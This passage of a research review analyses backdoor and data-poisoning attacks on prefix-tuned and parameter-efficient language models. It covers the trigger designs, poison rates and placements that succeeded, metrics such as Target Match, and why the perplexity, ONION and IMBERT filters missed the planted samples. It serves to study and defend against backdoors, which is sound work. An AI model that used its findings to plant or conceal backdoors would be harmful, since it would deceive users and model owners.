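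These run-time results are a best case, because the researchers added by hand any signatures that the search had missed. They argue that an attacker wouldn't know which signatures the defender had found, but an attacker with six triggers could try them all. The method also depends on a fixed output vector, so it may not find a backdoor like PETA's, which is trained to produce a label.

### Training a prefix that outweighs the backdoor

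The user can also try to make the prefix itself counteract the backdoor. Kim and colleagues do this in their defence, Obliviate, by adding two terms to the training loss:

L = L_task + a·L_amp + b·L_reg

The first extra term rewards large trained weights. PEFT parameters usually start close to zero and stay small compared with the base model's weights, so the backdoor dominates. In prefix tuning, the term enlarges the weights of the network that generates the prefix, which probably gives the prefix more influence on each layer's output.

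The second term penalises the length of the vector of attention scores. This discourages the model from concentrating its attention on a few words, as backdoored models often do when a trigger is present. For example, the length is about 0.72 if four words receive 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the attention, but 0.5 if each receives 25%. Training uses only clean text, but the more even spread of attention carries over to triggered text.

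The table shows attack success rates for prefix tuning on RoBERTa-base, in per cent, without and with the defence.

| Attack | Film reviews | News | Offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 100 → 4.6 | 100 → 2.0 | 100 → 0.2 |
| NeuBA | 99.9 → 8.5 | 100 → 2.7 | 99.8 → 3.5 |
| BadPre | 51.3 → 4.3 | 77.2 → 1.5 | 19.4 → 1.6 |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.2 points and rose slightly in some cases. BadPre's triggers seem to push nearly every text towards the same label, which lowers its starting figures because a text that already has that label can't be misclassified this way. With two equally common labels, the measured success rate can reach only about 50%, and with four about 75%. When Kim and colleagues counted only texts with other labels, BadPre's best trigger succeeded between 88.6% and 100% of the time.

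Obliviate barely reduces accuracy when the base model is clean. With prefix tuning, accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.79% to 93.63% on RoBERTa and from 89.95% to 89.84% on BERT, so a user can apply it without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. It also resisted an attacker who had adapted POR to the defence, limiting the attack's success rate to 4.8%. Cleaning the base model with an older method, RECIPE, was less effective, leaving POR with a success rate of 12.7% and reducing accuracy more.

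The defence is weaker against backdoors that target a particular task and don't rely on an inserted word. With prefix tuning, it reduced the success rate of a word trigger from 100% to 2.1% and of a writing-style trigger from 100% to 16.8%, but a sentence-structure trigger still worked 43.0% of the time. It also gave only partial protection when the model had to find the answer to a question in a passage, where POR's triggers lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 55.7 percentage points without the defence and by 27.5 with it.

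Obliviate strengthens the trained parameters so that they outweigh the base model. For poisoned training data, Zhu and colleagues recommend the opposite, limiting training so that the model doesn't learn the trigger. The two defences conflict for a user who suspects both the dataset and the model, and Kim and colleagues tested Obliviate only with clean training data.

### A backdoor that needs both the prompt and the trigger

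LMSanitator's search can start before the user trains anything, because the trigger already changes the output of the downloaded model. BadBone, Yang and colleagues' attack on image classifiers, is meant to stay hidden at that stage, because its backdoor needs both the trigger and a trained prompt. The trigger is a small white square, and the prompt is a border of trained pixels around the image.

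A prompt alone causes no visible problem. With a prompt, the poisoned version of BiT-M-RN50, the strongest of the three classifiers tested, labelled 93.38% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. To test the trigger alone, Yang and colleagues added the square to images from ImageNet, the 1,000-class dataset on which the classifiers were originally trained. Without a prompt, the poisoned models assigned 0.10% of these images to the attacker's class, the same as clean models.

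However, some of the figures in this test look wrong. The poisoned ResNet50 reportedly misclassified 24.16% of the images with the square, the same as the clean one, and the other two pairs of models also match to two decimal places. But poisoning had reduced ResNet50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.15% to 72.03%, so it should have misclassified about 28% even without the square. The researchers may have measured the clean model twice. The attack's training also doesn't explicitly teach the model to ignore the trigger when there is no prompt, so the claim that the backdoor stays dormant needs an independent check.

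If the claim is correct, a scan of the untuned model could find nothing even with the right trigger, and a clean result would reveal little about the system the user deploys. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* explains the failure of existing scanners this way, and Yang and colleagues give a similar explanation. But they ran their three detectors on models that already had a trained prompt. Neural Cleanse and ABS still passed all six poisoned models, while MNTD clearly flagged both versions of BiT-M-RN50. Dormancy can't explain the misses, because the prompt was present. Scanning the complete system is still better, since the backdoor could then respond, but these results show that it isn't sufficient.

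The attack relies on the victim following the publisher's instructions for matching the model's original classes to the new ones, and the attacker's data can't differ too much from the victim's. When the attacker prepared the model with photographs of faces and the victim's task was CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 79.26% of the time, but clean accuracy was only 11.50%, barely above the 10% expected by chance. Help Net Security describes the work as a laboratory demonstration and reports no known use against deployed systems.

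Yang and colleagues didn't test language models, so their results don't show that a backdoor in one can stay inactive until a prefix is added. PETA is the closest language-model attack, because it also prepares the base model for the victim's training. But Hong and Wang don't report what their triggers do before that training, and they didn't test prefixes. A direct test would be to run the same triggered texts through a poisoned language model with and without a prefix trained on clean data. If the attacker's output appeared only with the prefix, the two-part backdoor would work in language models too.

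## Poisoned training text against prefix-tuned text generators, 2023 to 2024

Training a prefix on text that contains planted samples can create a backdoor even if the base model is clean. Most early tests of poisoned soft prompts used classifiers. Shuli Jiang of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues at IBM Research tested models that generate text, and their two papers still contain the most detailed experiments on poisoning a prefix's training data.

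Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues compared prefix tuning with full fine-tuning on poisoned data in *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop on backdoors in December 2023. Their longer paper, *Turning Generative Models Degenerate* (July 2024), concentrates on prefix tuning. It varies prefix length and trigger design, and tests two filters, which missed most of the poisoned data.

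### The victim's own training poisons the prefix

The attacker takes some clean samples, inserts a trigger into each input, replaces each output with a text of their choice, and adds the results to the victim's training set. The victim then trains the backdoor into the prefix.

Jiang's attacker crafts only text, so Zhao and colleagues are wrong to write in the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that the attack "introduces adversarially crafted prefixes during fine-tuning". The base model stays frozen during prefix tuning, so *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) is also misleading when it describes a poisoning attack that uses prefix tuning "to fine-tune the base model". That description also makes it unclear who does the training.

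Owners could avoid an attacker's prefixes by training their own, but this would not protect them against poisoned text planted in the training data.

### Four datasets and sentences about Mars

Jiang and colleagues used T5-small, which has about 60 million parameters, to summarise documents, and GPT-2 to continue unfinished texts. The triggers were descriptions of the planet Mars, some of which they changed between the two papers.

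| Dataset | Text | Model | Training samples | Words in trigger, 2023 | Words in trigger, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| billsum | Bills from the US Congress | T5-small | 18,949 | 50 | 50 |
| xsum | News articles | T5-small | 56,670 | 8 | 13 |
| wikitext | Wikipedia articles | GPT-2 | 9,321 | 13 | 7 |
| aeslc | E-mails from the company Enron | GPT-2 | 5,884 | 3 | 3 |

In the 2024 paper, the trigger was always 3% to 4% as long as the average input, so longer texts had longer triggers. The trigger for Enron e-mails was "Mars fourth planet".

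In every case, the attacker's output was the same two sentences about tumour lysis syndrome, a medical emergency. They contained terms such as "hyperkalemia" that rarely appear in bills, news or office e-mails. The poison rate ranged from 1% to 10%, or about 190 to 1,900 planted samples in billsum and 59 to 590 in aeslc.

The researchers placed the trigger in three ways. "Fixed" placement puts it at the start of the text, "floating" placement puts it at a random point, and "pieces" placement splits it into three parts and scatters them.

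One example in the 2024 paper is a news article about a man who bought a struggling comedy club in Texas. A model with a poisoned prefix of 50 virtual tokens summarised it with a vague sentence about a golden age of comedy. When the researchers put the Mars sentence in front of the same article, the model wrote the tumour text word for word.

### Scoring a backdoor in generated text

The usual attack success rate doesn't work for summaries because they have no label to flip and an article can have many good summaries. Comparing the model's output with the attacker's text using ROUGE, a word-overlap score, can be badly misleading.

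A failed attack can look successful when it is measured by ROUGE score. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants every summary to begin with "The following news is fake:". The correct summary of one article has 17 words, so the attacker's version has 22. If the attack fails and the model writes the correct summary, all 17 words still appear in the attacker's version, which gives a ROUGE-1 score of 2 × 17 / (17 + 22), or 0.87. The score is high even though the summary lacks the phrase the attacker wanted to add.

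The opposite error occurs in text completion, where the model may write other text along with the attacker's passage. In one 2023 experiment on wikitext, ROUGE-1 was only 0.21, although nearly all of the attacker's medical terms appeared in the outputs.

Jiang and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called Target Match. The researcher picks a set T of distinctive phrases from the attacker's text and counts how many appear in each output. For a set D of test texts,

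Target Match(D) = average over x in D of (number of phrases from T in the output for x) / (number of phrases in T)

If T has four phrases and the summaries of three triggered articles contain four, three and none of them, Target Match is (1 + 0.75 + 0) / 3, or about 58%. In the fake-news example, the single target phrase is missing, so Target Match is correctly 0.

The same calculation on clean texts measures how dormant the backdoor is. If one of 100 clean summaries contains two of the four phrases and the others contain none, clean Target Match is 0.5 / 100, or 0.5%. The attacker wants this figure close to zero. ROUGE can't replace clean Target Match, because a model that labelled every ordinary article as fake news could still score 0.87 against the correct summaries. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) uses a similar measure, the false trigger rate, for models that describe code.

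Target Match is an average, so a score of 50% could mean that half the outputs contain every phrase or that every output contains half of them. In the 2023 summarisation experiments, the score nearly always reflected the share of outputs that contained every phrase. With floating triggers on billsum, for example, Target Match was 50.8%, and 50.7% of the outputs were close copies of the attacker's whole text.

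This makes it possible to estimate whether an owner would notice the backdoor by reading ordinary summaries. In that experiment, clean Target Match was 4.5%, so about one clean bill in 22 got the tumour text. An owner who read 50 summaries would have about a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. With fixed triggers, clean Target Match was 0.3%, so the chance would be about 16%.

The measure works only if the attacker wants particular words in the output. It couldn't score an attack that made summaries subtly more negative but used different words each time.

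### More virtual tokens, more successful attacks

In the 2024 paper, Jiang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data with fixed Mars triggers and varied the prefix from 20 to 80 virtual tokens. On billsum, Target Match rose from about 20% with 20 virtual tokens to nearly 100% with more than 40. Over the full range, it rose from 20% to 80% on wikitext and from 0% to almost 100% on aeslc.

This hardly showed in the usual quality scores. ROUGE-1 on clean bills stayed between 0.43 and 0.46, and clean perplexity on wikitext stayed between 25 and 26. (Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better.) On xsum and aeslc, clean scores improved slightly as the prefix grew. Clean Target Match on billsum even fell, so longer prefixes made the backdoor stronger while making it less active on clean inputs.

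Jiang and colleagues think a longer prefix has more capacity to distinguish triggered texts from clean ones. More virtual tokens can also take a larger total share of the attention, which may matter too. The experiment changes capacity and attention share at once, so it can't separate the two explanations.

Because the victim chooses the length, the same planted e-mails could do nothing in one company and work almost every time in another.

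An owner could use a short prefix as a precaution, but this may make the model perform worse. In the 2023 paper, clean prefixes on xsum had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.27 with 50 virtual tokens and only 0.18 with 30. On wikitext, a short prefix did not reduce performance, since clean perplexity was about 25.4 with either 20 or 80 virtual tokens. But even on wikitext, the protection depends on the trigger. The 20% success rate with 20 virtual tokens was for the seven-word trigger of 2024. With the 13-word trigger of 2023, and the same poison rate and prefix length, Target Match was 97.6%.

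### Why a single "cf" fails

The trigger word "cf" worked almost perfectly in Du and colleagues' poisoned classifiers. But in Jiang's text generators, with 5% of the training data poisoned, a single "cf" at the start of the text had almost no effect on two of the four datasets, including billsum, and was far weaker than the Mars trigger on the other two. Adding virtual tokens didn't make it effective on billsum.

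A longer prefix also made the poison easier to notice. With more than 40 virtual tokens on billsum, Target Match on clean inputs was above 10%, so medical terms appeared in summaries of ordinary bills even without the trigger.

Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that rare-word triggers don't work for text generation is too broad. In their own earlier experiment, the trigger failed only with prefix tuning, at least for T5-small on the billsum dataset. In 2023 they put "cf" in front of 10% of the training texts and trained the model once with full fine-tuning and once with prefix tuning. With full fine-tuning, the model copied the attacker's text perfectly whenever "cf" appeared. With prefix tuning, ROUGE-1 against the attacker's text was only 0.12, barely above the 0.09 that an unpoisoned prefix scored on bills with the Mars trigger.

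The frozen weights may explain the difference. For the prefix to respond to "cf", the base model has to preserve a signal of it across a bill that averages more than 1,600 words in this dataset. Full fine-tuning can change the weights to preserve that signal. Length is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Du and colleagues' soft prompts learned "cf" in long film reviews. Their models only had to change a single word, though, while a summariser has to start writing an entirely different text.

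### Longer triggers and better wording

To test trigger length separately, Jiang and colleagues repeated "cf" until the trigger was about as long as the Mars description, then shortened it in steps. On billsum, about 50 repetitions worked better than a quarter as many, producing more of the attacker's text on triggered bills, less of it on clean bills and better clean summaries. On wikitext and aeslc, the quarter-length triggers had almost no effect. This is unsurprising on aeslc, where a quarter of the three-word trigger is at most one "cf".

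Jiang and colleagues attribute the effect to the trigger's length relative to the text. The 2023 results suggest that this ratio alone doesn't predict whether an attack succeeds. Triggers made up 3.99% of the input on billsum and 3.92% on xsum. Yet with 1% poison and fixed triggers, Target Match under prefix tuning was 98.5% on billsum and 0.01% on xsum.

The number of planted samples doesn't explain this result either, since xsum had about 570 and billsum only about 190. Souly and colleagues found that the number of samples was a good predictor in other kinds of training, but that evidently doesn't hold across prefix-tuning tasks. The absolute length of the trigger is a plausible reason, because the billsum trigger had 50 words and the xsum trigger had eight. The datasets also differ in other ways, so checking this explanation would require a test on a single dataset.

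The trigger's length mattered more than its wording. When triggers were the same length, repeated "cf" and sentences about Mars worked about equally well in summarisation, and the Mars sentences worked better in text completion. Repeated "cf" looks much stranger than a sentence about a planet, but this gave it no advantage. A sentence contains several different words, and each may give the prefix a separate signal to use.

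### Full fine-tuning compared with prefix tuning

Only the 2023 paper compares the training methods. The table shows Target Match on triggered texts, in per cent, averaged over three runs. The percentages in the column headings are poison rates.

| Dataset | Training | Fixed, 1% | Fixed, 5% | Fixed, 10% | Floating, 5% | Pieces, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| billsum | Prefix | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 50.8 | 83.2 |
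| billsum | Full | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 67.7 | 84.4 |
| xsum | Prefix | 0.0 | 99.9 | 100 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| xsum | Full | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 97.3 | 98.8 |
| wikitext | Prefix | 16.0 | 97.6 | 82.5 | 97.5 | 90.6 |
| wikitext | Full | 0.1 | 3.6 | 44.6 | 61.0 | 42.2 |
| aeslc | Prefix | 1.7 | 79.3 | 86.4 | 39.8 | 92.5 |
| aeslc | Full | 0.0 | 21.4 | 78.5 | 66.0 | 66.1 |

In summarisation, full fine-tuning was at least as vulnerable as prefix tuning in every setting. The largest gap was on xsum at 1% poison, where the same poisoned articles backdoored a fully fine-tuned model but had no effect on a prefix. In text completion, prefix tuning was usually more vulnerable. With fixed triggers and 5% poison on wikitext, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time against a prefix and 3.6% of the time against full fine-tuning.

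Jiang and colleagues state that prefix tuning was more vulnerable than full fine-tuning on both completion datasets when at most 5% of the data was poisoned. In the table, however, full fine-tuning was more vulnerable with floating triggers on aeslc, by 66.0% to 39.8%. The gap was wider at 10% poison, at 94.0% to 54.2%.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the task, but the models, datasets or learning rates could also explain it. They used T5-small for all the summarisation and GPT-2 for all the completion, and the summarisation datasets were larger. The learning rate was 0.01 for prefixes and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. Rates for the two methods usually differ a lot, but Zhu and colleagues had shown that a low learning rate can itself hold back a backdoor. Training both models on both tasks would help separate these explanations.

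*SCOUT* (2025), a paper on detecting poisoned data, is consistent with Jiang's summarisation results. On classification tasks, full fine-tuning improved average clean accuracy by 6.3 points over parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA but made the models more susceptible to backdoors. The paper doesn't test text completion, where Jiang's ranking of the methods reversed.

Poisoning slightly lowered quality on clean inputs under both prefix tuning and full fine-tuning. On billsum, with 10% poison and fixed triggers, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.490 to 0.457 for prefix tuning and from 0.546 to 0.536 for full fine-tuning. The drop for prefix tuning is similar to the effect of training 30 virtual tokens instead of 50, so an owner could easily blame it on an ordinary setting.

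Some of the drop in clean score may not come from the backdoor. On XSum, the clean score of prefixes fell from 0.271 to 0.260 at 1% poison, where the attack failed completely, and stayed at 0.260 at 10%, where it worked. The working backdoor therefore seems not to have lowered the score any further.

### Where the trigger stands in the text

Fixed triggers worked best for summarisation in both papers, but their results differed for text completion. In the 2023 paper, scattered trigger pieces generally did best, except on wikitext at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. In the 2024 paper, fixed triggers did best on aeslc, followed by scattered pieces and then floating triggers.

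The disagreement on aeslc is probably due to chance. Both papers used the trigger "Mars fourth planet", 50 virtual tokens, 20 epochs and the same learning rate. In 2023, at 5% poison, pieces scored 92.5% and fixed triggers 79.3%, but the standard deviation for fixed triggers was 28.8 points over only three runs. With that much variation, repeating the experiment could easily reverse the order.

The wikitext results may vary just as much between separately trained models, though the reported runs don't show it. Clean perplexity on wikitext was identical to four decimal places in all three runs, so the researchers probably tested the same trained model three times.

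Fixed triggers should be easy for GPT-2 because it reads from left to right. Only the prefix affects a trigger at the start, so the trigger's internal vectors are the same in every e-mail. A floating trigger follows different words each time, so its vectors vary, and the prefix has to detect a range of vectors instead of one.

Truncation may be a much simpler explanation for the poor results of floating triggers in summarisation. Summarisation software commonly cuts long inputs to a fixed length, so a trigger beyond the cut never reaches the model. Jiang and colleagues don't discuss this, but their results fit it well. On xsum, floating triggers succeeded between 97.1% and 97.3% of the time in every setting where the attack worked at all, regardless of the training method or the amount of poison. A rate this constant suggests that the other 3% of triggers never reached the model. Bills are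 about four times as long as the news articles in xsum, and the best result for floating triggers on bills was 67.7%.

Truncation would also explain why floating triggers made the billsum backdoor less dormant. If truncation removes the trigger from a poisoned training sample, the sample becomes an ordinary bill with the tumour text as its summary, and training on such samples teaches the model to produce that text without a trigger.

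Scattered pieces would be more likely to leave some part of the trigger before the cut. They outperformed floating triggers on both summarisation datasets at 5% and 10% poison, which suggests that part of a trigger is often enough. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related result, that backdoors could still activate when long stretches of text separated the trigger's words or when some of those words were replaced. It also reports that one model can hold several triggers that don't interfere with each other.

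If truncation is the cause, floating triggers aren't inherently weak. An attacker who kept them near the beginning of the text might do much better than the results for bills suggest, and a defender who checked only the opening sentence could miss them.

### A memorised text that the model rarely starts

In the 2023 paper, Jiang and colleagues also measured what happens before a backdoor works. They appended the tumour text to e-mails from the test set and measured the perplexity of the combined text, with and without the trigger in the e-mail. The table shows the results for prefix tuning with fixed triggers.

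| Poison rate | Perplexity with trigger | Perplexity without trigger | Target Match with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.8 | 32.6 | 0% |
| 1% | 8.2 | 8.3 | 1.7% |
| 5% | 7.9 | 8.3 | 79.3% |
| 10% | 7.8 | 8.2 | 86.4% |

When 1% of the training text was poisoned, the 59 planted e-mails made the tumour text highly predictable to the model (low perplexity), but the model almost never wrote it. At 10%, the perplexity had hardly changed, but the model usually wrote the tumour text when the trigger was present.

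Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each word given the correct words before it. A model that has memorised a passage therefore scores well on everything after the opening, even if it would never begin the passage unprompted. The prefix apparently memorises the attacker's text first, and additional poisoned data mainly trains it to start that text when the trigger appears.

The trigger made little difference to the perplexity, so the memorised text is still present without it. A clean Target Match of zero means only that the model doesn't start the text. An investigator would have to guess the passage, but could then test for it without knowing the trigger by giving the model the first few words and checking whether it continues.

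### What a harder test would need

The attacker's text in these experiments is very easy to notice, because a user who asks for a summary of a news story can get a paragraph about tumour lysis syndrome instead. Jiang and colleagues chose this text because it is easy to count. They also list subtler goals that they didn't test, such as changing every number to zero or adding insults to an otherwise correct summary.

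The experiments' target output is probably also one of the easiest to learn. The prefix only has to memorise one passage and can ignore the rest of the input once it detects the trigger. To change the numbers in a summary, by contrast, the model must still read the document and otherwise summarise it correctly. A base model may already have the skills for this, but the experiments don't show whether a prefix would make it combine them reliably.

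All the natural-language triggers describe Mars, which is unrelated to bills, news and office e-mails. Jiang and colleagues expected unrelated sentences to make good triggers but did not compare them with related ones. For instance, a sentence about voting procedure might be harder to learn as a trigger in a collection of bills.

The models were small and already old at the time. The prefix-tuned T5-small also summarised worse than the fully fine-tuned version, with clean ROUGE-1 scores of 0.490 against 0.546 on billsum and 0.271 against 0.326 on xsum. The vague summary of the comedy-club story is typical of a weak system, which an owner with higher standards would probably not have deployed.

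### Evidence from larger models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated these experiments with prefix tuning on a larger model. Later work on text generation mostly uses other methods, especially LoRA. Its results support the view that poisoning is a threat in general, but they can't show how many virtual tokens or poisoned samples an attack on a large model's prefix would need.

The closest comparison is *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025), which used LoRA to train LLaMA-3.2-3B to follow instructions. That model is about 50 times the size of T5-small. With 2% of the training data poisoned, three backdoor attacks succeeded 84.9% to 88.9% of the time. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) also trained only LoRA parameters and used a writing style as the trigger, which is less conspicuous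 than a sentence about Mars.

Some generators can be backdoored with far less poisoned data than Jiang's prefixes. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* tested three code models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, and found that attack success remained high with less than 0.01% of the data poisoned. The attack on Jiang's xsum prefix failed even with more than 100 times that share poisoned.

The attacker may not have to supply the harmful text. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the planted training samples pair a trigger with a response that is only a harmless word of agreement. After fine-tuning, some models answered new unsafe requests with "Sure" and then continued with harmful content, but only when the trigger was present. Unlike Jiang's models, which had to memorise the attacker's passage, these models produced the harmful content themselves.

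There is also evidence that poisoned summaries can be less obvious. ProAttack, which uses the wording of an instruction as its trigger, also worked on summaries of radiology reports, with quality scores close to those of clean models, according to Help Net Security. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) poisoned nine summarisation models, from T5-small to the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna-13B. Their planted summaries reversed the sentiment, added toxic language, changed facts or introduced bias against certain groups, and the trained models kept their ROUGE scores. These attacks had no trigger, so the distortions could appear in summaries of ordinary documents. The results show that larger models can learn subtle distortions from planted text, but they do not show that a prefix could limit those distortions to inputs containing a trigger.

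## Why filters that read the text missed the poison

Anyone who read one of Jiang's planted samples would be suspicious, because a text that mentions Mars is paired with an output about tumour lysis syndrome. But few owners read 19,000 bills before training a summariser, so they rely on software that scores each text and removes the unusual ones. Jiang and colleagues tested two such filters on their own attack. Both missed most of the poison, and one was often no better than picking samples at random.

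### Dropping the most surprising samples

The first filter uses perplexity. For a text of n words w₁, w₂, …, wₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ))

where p is the probability that a language model gives each word. If every word gets a probability of 1/200, the perplexity is 200. Jiang and colleagues used a 5-gram model, which estimates each word's probability from the four words before it. Such models are fast, and CC-Net, a popular pipeline for cleaning web text, uses one. The filter scores every training sample and drops the 10% with the highest perplexity. Since the highest poison rate in the experiments was also 10%, a perfect filter could have removed all the poison.

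The table shows the share of poisoned samples that the filter caught, in per cent. The ranges cover poison rates from 1% to 10%.

| Dataset | Mars trigger | Repeated "cf" |
|---|---|---|
| billsum | 9–10 | 60–70 |
| xsum | 7–9 | 20–21 |
| wikitext | 4–8 | 5–8 |
| aeslc | 0–1 | 0–1 |

Dropping 10% of the samples at random would also remove about 10% of the poisoned ones, so with the Mars trigger the filter did no better than chance on any dataset. At a poison rate of 5%, billsum contains about 950 poisoned samples. The filter drops about 1,900 samples, but only about 85 of them are poisoned, so the remaining data is still about 5% poisoned.

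On aeslc, the filter did much worse than chance. At the same poison rate, the dataset has 294 planted e-mails. Removing the same number of e-mails at random would catch about 29 of them, but the filter caught at most one. Because it removed almost only clean e-mails, the poisoned share of the data rose from 5% to about 5.5%. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this result. The most surprising e-mails may be tables, lists and fragments. If the filter scored each e-mail together with its output, two grammatical sentences about a medical condition may have pulled the planted samples' scores towards the middle.

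The filter did better on the repeated "cf" samples in billsum, catching 60% to 70% of them, but that probably wouldn't have stopped the attack. At a poison rate of 5%, about 350 planted samples would remain, and in the 2023 experiments about 190 samples with the similarly effective Mars trigger had been enough on this dataset. The filter would also have removed about 1,300 clean bills. Jiang and colleagues measured only how much poison the filter caught, not how well a prefix trained on the filtered data would resist the trigger.

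### Deleting one word at a time

A perplexity score for a whole document can hide a single strange word. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed checking each word separately. Their filter cleans texts on their way into a finished model. It uses GPT-2 to compute the perplexity p₀ of the full text, deletes word i, computes the new perplexity pᵢ and gives the word a suspicion score:

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

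A high score means the text reads much better without the word. The filter removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. In one film review, the inserted trigger "mn" scored 148.78. Ordinary words can also score highly. In an untouched review, "soccer" scored 86.90.

ONION works fairly well against rare-word triggers in short reviews. On BERT with SST-2, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 40.3% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. It was less effective when the trigger was an inserted sentence, which still worked 75.6% of the time.

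Deleting words one at a time reveals little when the trigger is a full sentence, because its words fit together. If the trigger is "Mars is the fourth planet from the Sun", removing "fourth" barely changes how fluent the text is, and removing "planet" makes it less fluent. Deleting one word also reveals little when the trigger is "cf" repeated 50 times, because 49 copies remain.

Jiang and colleagues argued that ONION would therefore fail against their triggers, and that it would take too much computation on long texts, so they did not run it. ONION deletes each of a text's n words in turn, and GPT-2 has to score nearly n words after each deletion, so the work grows with n². A 20-word review takes about 400 word scores, while a 1,600-word bill takes about 2.6 million, 6,400 times as many.

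The argument about computation is strongest for cleaning a whole training set. An owner who used ONION as Qi and colleagues intended would run it only on texts that reach the model, which might be acceptable for a service that summarises a few bills a day. The argument about sentence triggers applies in both cases.

Later experiments on text generators support Jiang's prediction, though none used prefix tuning. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) reports that ONION missed far more poisoned inputs than it caught when the triggers preserved sentence structure. In *GradSentry* (2026), Zhao, Xu and colleagues tested ONION on Llama-2-7B trained with LoRA on four poisoned question-answering datasets. On three of them, a sentence trigger still worked 83% to 97% of the time, and even rare words worked 91% to 96% of the time. On the fourth, WebQA, ONION reduced both to below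 6%. A trigger in the style of the Bible worked at least 92% of the time on all four. ONION also removed words the model needed, which lowered accuracy by 8 to 25 percentage points.

### Looking for the words that get the most attention

The other filter that Jiang and colleagues ran looks for words that influence the poisoned model unusually strongly, rather than checking whether the text is fluent. He, Wang and colleagues developed it for BERT classifiers in *IMBERT* (2023), reasoning that a backdoored model relies on the trigger and disregards most other words.

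IMBERT scores each input token and removes the K tokens with the highest scores. One version runs the model, treats its predicted label as correct, and uses gradients to measure how strongly the loss depends on each token. The other adds up how much attention each token receives. On three datasets, the gradient version found 94% to 99% of rare-word triggers, while the attention version found 36% to 61%.

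Filters that remove the most important words can also remove the words that carry a text's meaning. In "a sometimes tedious film", the most important word is "tedious", and removing it hides the reviewer's opinion. When He and colleagues always removed the top three tokens from film reviews, the gradient version of the filter cut the success rate of a rare-word attack from 100% to 36.7%, but clean accuracy fell by 16.6 points. A more cautious version kept accuracy within about a point of its original level, but the attack still succeeded 60.4% of the time.

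Jiang and colleagues adapted the attention version. For T5-small, they measured attention to each input token from the part of the model that writes the summary. For GPT-2, they used its ordinary attention layers. They also set K to the exact length of the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know. The table shows the percentage of trigger tokens found at the same poison rates.

| Dataset | Trigger length as a share of the average text | Mars trigger | Repeated "cf" |
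|---|---|---|---|
| billsum | 3.4 | 7–39 | 5–11 |
| xsum | 3.3 | 4–6 | 1–2 |
| wikitext | 3.6 | 8–11 | 8–13 |
| aeslc | 3.9 | 9–11 | 9–10 |

Chance is lower for IMBERT than for the perplexity filter. If a text has 100 tokens and four belong to the trigger, picking four at random finds 4% of the trigger on average. Given the average text lengths, chance is between 3% and 4% on all four datasets. On xsum, IMBERT did only slightly better than chance for the Mars trigger and worse than chance for repeated "cf".

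The results on e-mails and Wikipedia look two to three times better than chance, but varying text lengths may account for part of this. If half the e-mails have 20 words and half have 134, for an average of 77, a three-word trigger is 13% of the short e-mails and 2.2% of the long ones, so chance averages 7.6%. Truncation could have a similar effect on billsum. If the software keeps only the first 500 words of a bill, including a 50-word trigger at the start, the trigger makes up 10% of what the model reads.

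The clear exception is the Mars trigger on billsum, where IMBERT found 38% to 39% of the trigger's tokens once the poison rate reached 5%. That is higher than any reasonable estimate of chance, so attention did concentrate on the trigger. At a poison rate of 1%, however, IMBERT found only 7%, although the same trigger and poison rate had produced a nearly perfect backdoor in the 2023 experiments. Apparently, a backdoor can work at poison rates too low to make the trigger's words stand out this way.

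The filter may have missed the trigger partly because a prefix can raise the trigger's attention ranking only indirectly, through its effect on later layers. Earlier layers may also have copied information about the trigger to other positions by the time the model starts writing a summary. High attention on those positions would then lead the filter to remove the wrong words.

The stronger, gradient-based version of IMBERT appears to be untested on prefix-tuned generators. It would need a new definition of the model's prediction, such as the probability of the summary it has just generated, but the rest of the method could stay the same. Jiang's results show the failure of only one version of IMBERT, which was the weaker version even on BERT.

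### Fluent triggers, long texts and weak filters

Jiang and colleagues conclude that existing defences are ineffective and that owners need better ones. Three problems could explain the failure, and each would need a different remedy.

The comparison on billsum is the best evidence that fluent triggers are a problem. The same filter caught 60% to 70% of the samples with repeated "cf" but no more than 10% of those with the Mars trigger, although the triggers were equally long. The difference was smaller on xsum, and there was almost none on wikitext or aeslc. Fluency can't be the main reason the filter failed on those last two datasets, because the filter also missed nonsense strings there.

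Perplexity is an average over all the words in a text, so the same trigger raises it less in a longer text. Suppose an ordinary bill has a perplexity of 200, and a trigger makes up 3% of the text. If each "cf" has a probability of one in a million, the bill's perplexity rises to about 258. If the words of a Mars sentence are half as probable as ordinary words, it rises to only about 204, which would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation between bills.

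The filter probably worked better on some datasets than others because perplexity varies less among their clean samples. Length alone doesn't explain the results, since the filter worked best on the bills, which were by far the longest texts. The triggers also made up a similar share of the text on every dataset, so they were diluted about equally. Bills share much of their legal language, so a rise in perplexity from 200 to 258 might put a bill in the top 10%. E-mails range from careful prose to pasted tables, so an e-mail with the same rise could fail to stand out.

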